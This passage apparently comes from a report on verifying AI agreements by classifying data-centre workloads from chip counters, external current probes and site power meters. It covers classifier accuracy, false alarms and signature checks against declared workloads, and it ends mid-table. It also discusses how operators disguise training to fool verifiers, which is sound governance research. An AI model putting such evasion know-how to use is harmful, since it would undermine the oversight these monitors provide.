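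Even an operator with full access may need more than chip readings to tell what a job is doing. An idle chip shows zero utilisation whether it is waiting for data or its job has crashed. To reduce idle time in its own research clusters, Nvidia built a monitoring layer that matched chip readings with the phase each job had reached, so that researchers could see what was causing the idle time.

The process that Heim and colleagues sketch also combines usage readings with customers' declarations. A cloud company would list its hardware configurations that are big enough for frontier training, record known workloads on each, and use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then ask customers to declare what they intended to run, and would check their answers with the classifier. A customer could, for example, declare that it had trained several small models instead of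 one large one, which might put it under different rules.

### Ordinary use of real clusters

Weakley, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, examined 295,470 jobs at Indiana University for which users had requested graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. In 53% of the jobs, the GPUs did nothing. The researchers suspect that many of these users were still learning the system, since several surges in jobs came at the start of a semester. Average GPU utilisation was 11% across all jobs and 26% among those that used the GPUs at all. Developers who pay for thousands of chips presumably waste fewer of them, but the study shows that billed hours can be a poor measure of the work done.

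The utilisation figures were also hard to interpret. In late 2022, many jobs on one cluster had utilisation of up to about 30%, another group had more than 65%, and few fell in between. Weakley and colleagues, who had access to the machines and their users, suggested that the split might reflect users' experience, how well they had optimised their code, or limits on certain algorithms, but did not settle on one cause. An outsider might have taken the two groups for different types of work, such as inference and training.

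Software on the clusters had logged the names and locations of 645 applications. To find out which belonged to AI projects, a panel of experts compared these records with researchers' descriptions of their projects, which were in effect declarations. The applications that the panel linked to AI accounted for about 63% of the total running time. Python scripts made up more than 99% of that time, so the programming language gave little clue to what a program did. The panel sorted applications only into AI and non-AI, without trying to separate training from inference.

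On another university cluster, departments that an outsider might not associate with AI reserved most of the GPU time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days in which 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The departments of chemistry and of chemical and biological engineering together reserved about 61% of the GPU time, and computer science reserved 4.9%. The department labels come from users' account groups, which are also administrative records. They don't show what the chips were doing, because a chemist may be simulating a molecule or training a neural network.

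Training a classifier requires correctly labelled recordings, which are scarce. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, released monitoring logs from a research cluster at MIT. The collection later grew to more than 2 terabytes, of which only about 2 gigabytes had labels. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the team ran well-known neural networks on the cluster and labelled the resulting 3,430 jobs, so it knew what each job was running without having to identify other users' workloads.

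Tang and colleagues describe the labelled jobs as AI training jobs, so a classifier built on them learns to tell one neural network from another and has no examples of inference to compare with training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nevertheless cites the accuracy of such classifiers as accuracy in identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues are more careful, noting that researchers who run their own test jobs probably use more uniform software and data than real customers, and typically test only a few hardware configurations.

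Even with these standard jobs, most of the methods that Tang and colleagues tested were least accurate at classifying the beginning of a job. They took one-minute samples from the beginning, the middle and random points of each job. They suggest the beginning is harder because preparing and loading data may look much the same whichever network the job goes on to train.

Microsoft's Azure cloud provides clearer evidence that training and inference differ. Patel, Choukse and colleagues found in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* that the chips in training clusters reach their power peaks together. At its peak, a training cluster came within about 3% of its power limit, while inference clusters left about 21% unused. In *training vs inference*, Lockwood quotes the same researchers' finding that power use during inference has two phases, starting with a spike.

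But Microsoft already knew what the clusters in the comparison were used for. A difference between two known groups doesn't show that a verifier could classify an individual unknown cluster, particularly one that does both kinds of work. Inference also varies a lot. *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes phases that last only milliseconds and differ in power and heat. The workload also depends on the model's size, how the operator divides it among chips, and quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal) adds that a site's total power depends on how its chips' busy and idle periods happen to coincide. An honest operator could therefore change its readings just by compressing its chatbot or gaining customers.

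### Difficulties that better data would reduce

Scientific computing, such as a climate simulation, can look like AI training from outside. The simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, which calculate one time step, exchange results and begin the next. This can produce regular rises and falls in power use and network traffic, as training does.

Counters inside the chip could help to tell the two apart. Heim and colleagues note that AI programs commonly use numbers with fewer digits than most scientific programs do, so it would help to count the operations at each level of precision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions another sign, the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is the basic step in a neural network. The H100 already has counters for operations and instructions, but according to Heim and colleagues,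 cloud companies don't usually collect data this detailed on individual customers.

Some work belongs to both categories. Tang and colleagues ran networks including SchNet and DimeNet, which predict the properties of molecules. Training one of them is both AI training and chemistry, so a more precise counter would not show whether a limit on AI training should apply to it.

At Indiana University, when two users each ran a job on one GPU of the same server, the monitoring system sometimes credited both jobs with the activity of both GPUs. Weakley and colleagues corrected this by recording only the GPUs that each job was allowed to use. They also added the GPUs' serial numbers and the start time of each process. The database also cut off very long records, which were most likely to come from long jobs on many GPUs. This affected very few jobs, but a verifier looking for large training runs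 would care about those jobs.

Better record-keeping can solve such problems if someone records each job or chip separately. A verifier with only a site-wide meter would also need meters closer to the chips, or the operator's records of which job ran where.

A developer might train a model on 2,000 chips from one cloud company, generate data for it on 2,000 from another, and serve the finished model on 2,000 from a third, perhaps because none of them had 6,000 available. Each company could classify its own part correctly without knowing about the other parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main limitation of cloud records, which cover one provider at a time and leave out chips that developers own.

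Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can fairly easily link workloads in its own data centres, but several companies would need a secure way to share information without exposing customers or breaking competition law. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that companies could report large workloads to each other or to a central body, with identifiers in place of customers' names. In the example, pooled reports would show that one customer had used all 6,000 chips. They would not necessarily show that the data from the second company had gone into the model at the first, but the developer could declare that connection.

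Heim and colleagues also expect the scale of frontier training to limit the problem. If a reporting threshold is slightly above the computation used for current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold. Few cloud companies have enough chips to run a share that large. The argument is much weaker for a run that needs only twice the threshold, because a developer could split it evenly among three providers.

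**New chips and methods.** Heim and colleagues warn that the patterns in usage data depend on a model's design and training algorithm, both of which change. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) gives an example from inference, a system that reads prompts on one group of chips, generates text on another, and limits the power of the chips that generate text. The best limit varies between chip generations. It also varies between models, because some use only part of their weights for each token, which leaves the chips with power to spare.

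An operator might adopt such a system simply to save electricity. Its chatbot's power readings would then change, though users might notice no difference. The chips that only read prompts would calculate intensively, without the quieter periods in which a chip generates text. A classifier trained on ordinary chatbot servers might mistake these chips for ones used in training.

The remedy is to keep making new recordings. A cloud company can do this on its own hardware, but a foreign government usually can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state could give verifiers temporary access to its code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the data centre being verified. The paper still describes classification as difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. Even with an honest operator, the verifier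 would need access again after any major change in hardware or software, because the old examples would be outdated.

### Where training and inference overlap

Better measurements don't help when the categories themselves overlap. Several common activities use inference to produce or improve a model, or combine inference with training:

| Activity | What happens | What a rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
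| Reinforcement learning | A model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely | Does generating the answers count as training? |
| Synthetic data generation | A model writes text from which another model later learns | Does the writing count towards the later training run? |
| Distillation | A small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs | Does the larger model's work count towards training the small one? |
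| Evaluation | A model answers test questions without changing its weights | Are tests in the middle of a training run part of it? |
| Online learning | A model serves users while its operator keeps updating its weights | Is the whole service a training run? |

Generating synthetic training data can look much the same as ordinary inference in usage data. One company might have its model write ten million practice problems to train next year's model, while another has the same model summarise ten million documents for an insurer. If the prompts and answers are of similar length, both jobs would put much the same load on the chips. Network traffic might show whether the text left the site, but the output of plenty of ordinary work also stays there, such as a company's analysis of its own records.

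Evaluation causes a different problem. Developers often interrupt training to test the model, and during a test the chips perform only forward passes. A classifier that labels every minute separately would label these short periods as inference, even though they fall in the middle of a training run. The labels would accurately describe what the chips were doing, but they would be misleading if the rule treated the run as a single project.

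#### A reinforcement-learning run on 1,000 chips

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to math problems. Of its 1,000 chips, 800 generate answers and 200 use the scored answers to update the weights. A classifier that examined each chip separately and without error would report 80% inference and 20% training.

The classifier is right if the agreement restricts only updates to a model's weights. If the agreement restricts all computation that serves training, all 1,000 chips count as training and the classifier has mislabelled 800 of them, even though its measurements are the same.

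The answer also changes if the verifier counts operations instead of chips. For a model with N weights, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the company trains on every generated token once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations, even though it occupies four-fifths of the chips. This can happen because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. In this example, a chip that generates text performs a twelfth as many operations per second as one that updates weights. If the company discarded three out of four answers before training, generation would take 8N operations for every 6N of training, or 57% of the total.

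The definition could decide whether the run is legal. Suppose the company discards nothing and the whole run takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Weight updates then take 0.9 × 10^24 and generation takes 0.3 × 10^24. The draft treaty's limit is 10^24 operations, so the run is legal if only the updates count but illegal if generation counts too.

More data could help a verifier notice that the two groups of chips belong together. After an update, the 200 chips have to pass the new weights to the other 800, or the answers will come from an outdated model. With 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy is 200 gigabytes. Repeated transfers of that size would be strong evidence that the groups are linked, since an ordinary chatbot receives new weights much less often. But the verifier would still not know whether to count the 800 chips' work as training.

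No sensor can settle that, because the dispute is about the rule, not what the chips did. The agreement has to define which operations count. The company can then declare which chips generate answers for the training run, which model they use, and how many of the answers go into training. If another 300 chips run the same model for paying customers, the declaration can list them separately, even though per-chip measurements might look nearly identical for the two groups.

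The parties could also write the rule so that it depends less on classification. Most chips used to run AI can also train it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the report by its staff members Scher and Thiergart. The report suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for a chatbot's text but not for the data that chips exchange during training.

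Such a limit would make it much harder for the 200 chips in the example to train together, because they wouldn't fit into one group. The other 800 could still generate answers, which are only text and could go to another site for training. The limit would therefore help enforce a rule about weight updates much more than a rule about everything that contributes to training. It would also hamper honest operators whose permitted work needed fast connections among more than 128 chips.

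### Purpose and the identity of the model

Many rules depend on facts that usage data doesn't contain. The rescinded US reporting order, for example, set its threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The estimate of 6N operations per token is the same whether the tokens represent words or genes. A regulator who knew from perfect measurements that a company had used 10^24 operations to train a model would still not have known whether the company had to report it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies currently cannot verify what data a customer trained on, or which model a customer is running, without direct access to the customer's code or data.

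Usage data can sometimes narrow down what a workload might be. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) notes that earlier studies used monitoring data to recognise jobs that ran the same application. Classifiers built by Tang and colleagues could often identify which of several known networks a job was training. But this kind of recognition relies on earlier recordings, which don't exist for a developer's new model.

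Recognising a model's design also isn't enough to identify the model. Suppose the operator of the invented data centre replaced its approved chatbot with a copy it had fine-tuned to help people make weapons. The new model would have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and the chips would perform the same sequence of calculations with different numbers. If prompts and answers stayed about the same length, a verifier probably wouldn't notice the replacement from power or utilisation data.

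Workloads with similar usage data can also have different purposes. One company might fine-tune a model to summarise hospital records, while another uses the same amount of data to remove a model's refusals to dangerous requests. A hundred short training runs might be experiments for a large model or coursework by a hundred students. Account records may help show whether the customer is a university or an AI developer, but not what a particular run is for.

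A declaration can include facts missing from usage data, such as the model, the training data and the purpose. But to confirm that the chips ran the approved weights, the verifier would need evidence from the computation itself, such as a sample of prompts and answers that it could reproduce with the declared model.

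## What experiments on workload classifiers found

Power readings cannot reveal a workload's purpose or which model it runs. Three studies in 2026 tested the narrower question of whether a chip is training at all. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from inside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole site. All three methods could usually recognise training when nobody disguised it. How much that would help a verifier depends on how closely the test workloads resemble those of a real data centre and on how rare forbidden training is.

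### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari ran programs of known type on nine models of Nvidia chip, from the RTX 4050 in a laptop to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, and recorded nine readings a second from each. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 were idle chips or other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The models trained included small image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights, and the researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

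They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Some features are averages, such as mean power. Others describe change over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls or whether memory use is growing. The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and then votes for a category. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random selection of examples and features.

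For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the task between two forests. One classifies work as AI or not, and the other classifies AI work as training or inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because it might otherwise just learn how much power the chips and models in the experiment drew.

They measured accuracy by dividing the runs into five groups, training the classifier on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had served as the test. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows from training workloads (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Windows of only five seconds gave almost the same accuracy. A simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights reached 89.8% accuracy, which means that much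 of the information lies in how the features combine.

A separate test on an H100 showed why a classifier needs data on how readings change over time, not just their averages. The researchers set up 286 kinds of non-training work and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of calculations a chip performs for every byte it moves to or from memory. For 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training. Language models that were only reading prompts could match training almost exactly. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary data centre.

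The paper presents the 98.2% figure as the result for undisguised work, but the calculation used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones. Most programs also ran several times, and the five groups kept each run whole but could separate runs of the same program, so the classifier had often been trained on other runs of the program it was tested on. In a stricter test, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on all the undisguised programs except one and tested it on that one. It averaged 97.6%, so training on other runs of the same program explains little of the result.

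They also compared the power sensor in one desktop chip with a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt on the chip's sensor corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the plug, so the sensor was fairly accurate on a machine whose owner had no reason to falsify its readings.

### Moving a classifier to another chip

A verifier may have to monitor a type of chip it has never been able to test. To see whether a classifier would still work, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of their nine chip models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was above 99% on the B200 and 100% on the other eight.

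The results were often much worse when the classifier learned from only one chip model. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another stayed above 90% accuracy, but those trained on a single consumer chip often labelled fewer than half of the windows from data-centre chips correctly. Since 62% of all the runs were training, labelling every window "training" would probably have been more accurate.

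Rahman and Tajdari consider the single-chip results irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect recordings from many kinds of chip. That is reasonable for a regulator whose data centres use Nvidia hardware. However, the ninth chip they tested on was always somewhat similar to chips in the training data. For example, the classifier they tested on the B200 had been trained on recordings from the A100, H100 and H200, which are also made by Nvidia and report the same nine readings. Those recordings probably also included many of the same programs.

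Chips from other manufacturers would be a harder test, and the researchers list AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon among those they did not try. To check a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips, a verifier would first have to find readings equivalent to Nvidia's, then obtain either labelled recordings from those chips or evidence that the Nvidia recordings were good enough.

### The cost of finer counters

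Rahman and Tajdari did not use the chips' finer counters, which record individual kinds of operation, because reading them had greatly slowed jobs in an earlier project. In that project, described in *Wave* (2026), Xu, Gong and colleagues read 24 counters for every kernel, one of the many small programs that make up a job on a chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this distinguished families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would have taken 13 to 54 hours.

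No commercial data centre could run like that continuously, but a verifier might accept the delay for a short spot check, and another tool might read similar counters with less delay. The project's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses Nvidia's Nsight Compute, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a debugging tool unsuited to constant monitoring. They suggest other counters that would add information to their nine readings, such as the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplication units and the traffic on its fast links to other chips.

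Their accuracy looks higher than that of Xu and colleagues, but the two projects involved different tasks. Distinguishing families of inference workloads may well be harder than distinguishing inference from training.

### Measuring current from outside

An operator who controls a chip's software could falsify any of these counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. A verifier could own such a probe, and so would not have to trust any data from the chip.

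The experiment used 930 recordings, each five seconds long. The chip ran 17 language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, either for inference or for one of three kinds of training. It also ran 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

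Some of those models were closely related. Qwen3, for example, comes in three sizes, which the researchers counted as three models, so a classifier tested on one size could have learned from another. The result is good evidence that the classifier recognises new models, but weaker evidence that it recognises entirely new designs.

The recordings also show that training can be recognized by a drop in current after the forward and backward passes. The chip is then updating the model's weights, and it draws less current because it is mostly moving data to and from memory. Inference has no such stage. The pattern is slow enough for much cheaper equipment to detect. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still around 95%.

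Their inference runs read prompts but generated no text. This kept the comparison clean, because training and inference used the same models and batch sizes and differed only in the task. However, it left out generating answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot does. A classifier's errors can depend heavily on such choices. Kimpson applied two published versions of the classifier to his own H200 recordings. One labelled 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, while the other, which had also been trained on examples of disguised training, labelled all of them as training.

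Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware to install the probes, and probably a continuous presence on site. With one probe per chip, the hypothetical data centre would need 10,000 probes, all protected against tampering.

### A training cycle in a site's power

A single meter at the site's input would be far easier to install, but it would measure only the site's total power draw. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether the cycle of a large training run would still be visible in that total. In their model, each cycle takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. The chips calculate for 55–80% of that time, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results.

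A spectrum shows how much of the variation in a signal occurs at each frequency. A perfectly steady training run whose signal repeated once a second would produce a narrow peak at one cycle per second, or 1 hertz (Hz). Simulated inference varied more than training within the range of frequencies the researchers searched, but its spectrum had no such peak.

Real training runs have a less steady cycle because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run and shifts the peak's frequency. A detector that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency can therefore miss such runs. In the simulation, this kind of detector caught 98% of runs with a steady cycle, 59% when the frequency typically varied by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it typically varied by 0.4 Hz.

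Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving peak. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and calculates a spectrum for each. It then searches for a path through the spectra that stays on high peaks without jumping around too much. The score of the best path is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

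Here k_j is the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, numbered in steps of 0.0625 Hz. L(k_j, j) is the logarithm of the signal's power at that frequency divided by the median for the frame, so a high peak adds to the score. The second sum subtracts one point for every step that the path moves between frames. A real training cycle can drift and still score well, because its high peak adds more to the score than the moves subtract. Random fluctuations also produce a best path, but its score is usually low.

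The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would trigger an alarm. At that setting, the detector caught all the simulated training runs whose frequency wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of those with the largest wander they tried, 1.5 Hz. These results required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the rate that Rahman and Tajdari used on individual chips, detection fell to 33% because many cycles were too fast for the meter to follow.

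These results come from synthetic traces, in which the researchers chose the strength of the fluctuations in inference and assumed that one large job accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power. Their measurements on a single A100 can't confirm the pattern, because the training cycle changed the chip's power draw by only about 0.4%. The deep dips in the model occur when many chips pause together to exchange results, which a lone chip doesn't do. Kimpson and colleagues plan a study with many real chips and an external meter, but did not have the hardware for it.

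#### Other work with a regular cycle

Workloads other than training can also draw power in a regular cycle. In a further simulation, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that used several features of the power signal, and tested them on five workloads that did not train a model. One was a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and another was a chatbot that received requests at regular intervals. Every classifier labelled all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings.

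Something similar could happen at an honest site, for example if an operator processed a large batch of documents overnight, with many chips starting and finishing each step together. The hardware can also produce cycles. On the real A100, the chip's power management caused an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied, which is within the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier keep a list of such oscillations for each facility.

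The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to the honest work in the simulation. A real site that ran batch jobs every night could have a much higher rate, and the verifier would have to measure the rate there using periods known to contain no training.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the verifier checks each job once with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The classifier has 98.9% recall, so it flags about 99 of the 100 training jobs. Its false-positive rate is 3.06%, so it also flags about 303 of the 9,900 other jobs. Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct, even though the classifier is about 97% accurate on this mix of jobs.

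The reason is that honest jobs outnumber training jobs by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them still produces many false alarms. If *p* is the share of jobs that are training, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same classifier gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Training jobs among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
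|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

In the experiment, 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct. That is close to the figure in the first row of the table because roughly half of the test windows came from training. Researchers need many windows from training runs to teach a classifier, but a site that claims to run only a chatbot should have very few.

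With 100 training jobs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for 90% to be correct. A verifier could lower the rate by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training jobs.

Even at the original setting, the alarms would be useful for screening, because the verifier would examine 402 jobs instead of 10,000 and still find 99 of the 100 training jobs. Whether the 303 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an examination involves. Asking the operator to explain each one would be tedious, but sending inspectors that often without cause could end the agreement.

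The job mix here is invented, and the published rates apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A one-hour job has 120 windows. If errors were independent and the verifier flagged a job after a single flagged window, it would flag about 98% of honestly declared one-hour jobs. If it required more than half of the windows to be flagged, it would flag almost none.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A classifier that mistakes a job for training in one window will probably do so again in the next, because the job is still doing the same thing. If 3% of honest jobs resembled training from start to finish, longer observation would not help. The window-level rates do not show how much errors cluster within jobs.

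Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect of longer observation in their simulation. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day from one meter. They therefore combined the evidence from the day's windows into a single test. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms in total. They warn that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated than the simulated ones, for instance if the same background work continued for weeks.

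A correct alarm may not indicate a violation either. If 90 of the 100 training jobs were small runs that the agreement allowed, only about 10 of the 402 alarms would come from forbidden jobs. Declaring the permitted runs would explain 89 of the alarms, but the 303 false ones would remain.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

The experiments were tiny compared with the data centres that an agreement would cover. Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 hours of chip time in total, which the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre would use in 42 seconds. The average run took less than three minutes, whereas frontier training can last for months. Some of the classifier's features describe how memory fills up in the first 30 seconds, which a verifier who started watching in the middle of training would miss.

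Every run used at most eight chips, all in one server. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models small enough to fit on it. Larger clusters could make training easier to recognise, because their chips have to exchange far more data. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to hide than training on one, and they think their classifier learned to recognise traffic on Nvidia's fast links between chips. None of the nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier could have detected it only indirectly, for instance through its effect on power, and it is unclear whether the same signs would appear in a cluster of thousands of chips.

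Rahman and Tajdari also say that they did not test inference for a service with many simultaneous users, which is what the invented data centre declares. A public chatbot's load changes with the time of day and the length of users' prompts. The classifier's false-positive rate on such a service could be higher or lower than 3.06%, and a verifier would need recordings from real services to measure it.

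When operators are honest, the experiments are still evidence against the view of Harack and colleagues that workloads are very difficult to classify reliably, at least when a chip is doing only training or only inference. Both laboratory studies classified such workloads with high accuracy, and they used quite different signals from each other. The experiments provide much less evidence about work in which the categories overlap, such as reinforcement learning, which none of the three studies lists among its workloads.

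Rahman and Tajdari go further, saying that monitoring ordinary chip readings is a viable governance mechanism and that defenders have a structural advantage over operators who hide training. The researchers still caught most of the training they disguised, but detection fell to about 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test and to 27% of five-minute windows in the hardest simulated test.

Scher and Thiergart's earlier doubts were about a well-resourced state, which could run any code it liked to make its chips' activity misleading. Rahman and Tajdari did not test such an opponent. They wrote all their disguised programs with PyTorch, a standard AI software library, and left specially written low-level code to future research.

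The optimistic conclusion also depends on hardware that protects the readings. The chip would have to stop the operator from altering the readings before the monitor reads them, sign them so nobody could substitute old ones, and prevent anyone from replacing the monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari describe their work as turning a machine-learning problem into a hardware security problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this. The external probe and the site meter avoid this difficulty, but nobody has shown that either works on a cluster of thousands of chips.

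## Testing usage data against a declared workload

A classifier trained on labelled examples has to recognise AI training with any model, software or chip. The operator of the invented data centre has declared something much narrower, that its chips serve a chatbot. A verifier can record usage data while the chips run that chatbot and later test whether new readings still match. This signature check flags any departure from the recordings, whether the cause is training, a climate simulation or a faulty program.

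Testing usage data against a declared workload avoids some of the difficulties that honest operators cause a classifier. Processing a batch of documents overnight may draw power in a regular cycle, as training does, but the verifier would expect that cycle if the operator had declared the batch and the verifier had recorded it. The verifier can also check chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning against their declaration, although the agreement must still specify whether that work counts as training.

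The check depends on measurements and on a rule that operators must declare every workload, which an agreement can include. Kimpson notes that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended, because honest users keep doing new things. The rule permits only declared workloads, so any undeclared workload breaks it, even if it is harmless.

### What the verifier has to know in advance

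Scher and Thiergart describe the procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while inspectors read the code and record power, network traffic or other usage data. The inspectors then give up access to the code and monitor only the usage data. If the new data differ too much from the recordings, the inspectors read the code again to find out whether the operator has broken the agreement or the recordings are out of date.

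This procedure removes the need to transfer a classifier from other chips and software. It also makes it harder to disguise training as inference. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training keeps chips 40% busy on average and inference 20%. A developer could match the inference figure by training at half speed, and a government might accept the delay. But to pass a signature check, the training would have to produce usage data resembling that of a particular chatbot on a particular kind of cluster.

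Inspectors would need temporary access to some of the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with their home country, perhaps until the secrets are obsolete, which could take months or a couple of years. Users' data would need less exposure because the operator can use harmless prompts during the recording. A model should produce much the same readings when it answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. Inspectors would also have to be sure that the code they read was the code the chips ran, and it is unclear how much access that would take.

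Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared work on its own secured hardware and records it there. This requires sufficiently similar chips, and someone could have tampered with the verifier's chips before delivery. The three approaches need different things in advance:

| | Classifier | Signatures from the monitored chips | Signatures from the verifier's chips |
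|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of forbidden work | Needed, including likely disguises | Not needed to build the check | Not needed to build the check |
| Recordings of permitted work | The verifier's own examples | Every declared workload | Every declared workload |
| Access to the operator's code | None | Temporary, renewed after major changes | Enough to run the declared work |
| What has to stay the same | Patterns across different chips and software | Readings over time | Readings over time and between chips |
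| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work differs from the declaration | The work differs from the declaration |

### The first experiment

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had based a signature check on measurements from outside the chip. His own experiment, from November 2026, used one Nvidia H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings of its supply current. Every AI workload ran the same kind of language model, with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. Other recordings contained ordinary training, training he had disguised in five ways, and programs unrelated to AI.

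Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, which describe the shape of the fluctuations in the current but not their overall size. He then fitted a one-class model, which learns from a single category of examples, to 680 windows of declared work and no windows of AI training. The model is an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cutoff at random and splits the windows into two groups. A window that is unlike the others soon ends up alone, so the model gives a high score to any window that it can isolate in a few splits.

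A score is useful only with a threshold. Kimpson took 340 windows of declared work from a different day, half of them text generation and half idle time, and calculated their scores. He then set the threshold τ at the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of those scores do not exceed:

τ = Q₀.₉₅ { s(x) : x is a window in the separate recordings }

Here s(x) is the score of window x. About 17 of the 340 windows score above τ = 0.629. The separate recordings matter because a model may give more normal scores to the windows it was trained on than to new windows of the same work.

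The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. On Kimpson's held-out test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. He also ran it as a continuous monitor, which started a new window every second and raised an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The test day included bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in the middle of text generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began, presumably from the previous burst. In the others, the alarm came a median of three seconds after the first training step. The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

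The results barely changed when Kimpson varied the quantile between 90% and 99%. But he did not test an opponent who adjusted the disguise to this check, and his recordings left out the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies.

An alarm from this monitor cannot distinguish training from other undeclared work. Undeclared programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm for 99.8% of the time they ran, and their scores fell in the same range as training scores. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an inquiry. An operator would have to declare maintenance too, because a technician's diagnostic program could set off the monitor as easily as a hidden training run.

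Kimpson also trained a classifier on recordings from the same chip, using both the declared work and labelled training. It did nearly as well, wrongly flagging 1.5% of text-generation windows. A different classifier, trained on recordings of other workloads made with the same chip and probe, did much worse and flagged every window of prompt reading. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recording the declared work, which helps either method. The signature check's advantage over a classifier is that the verifier can build it without examples of training.

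### When nobody records one of the workloads

Inspectors can leave something out by mistake. In Kimpson's example, an operator honestly declares all three activities but the inspectors record only text generation. What happens next depends on whether the missing work appears in the recordings that set the threshold:

| Model learned from | Threshold set from | Idle time on the test day | Training bursts |
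|---|---|---|---|
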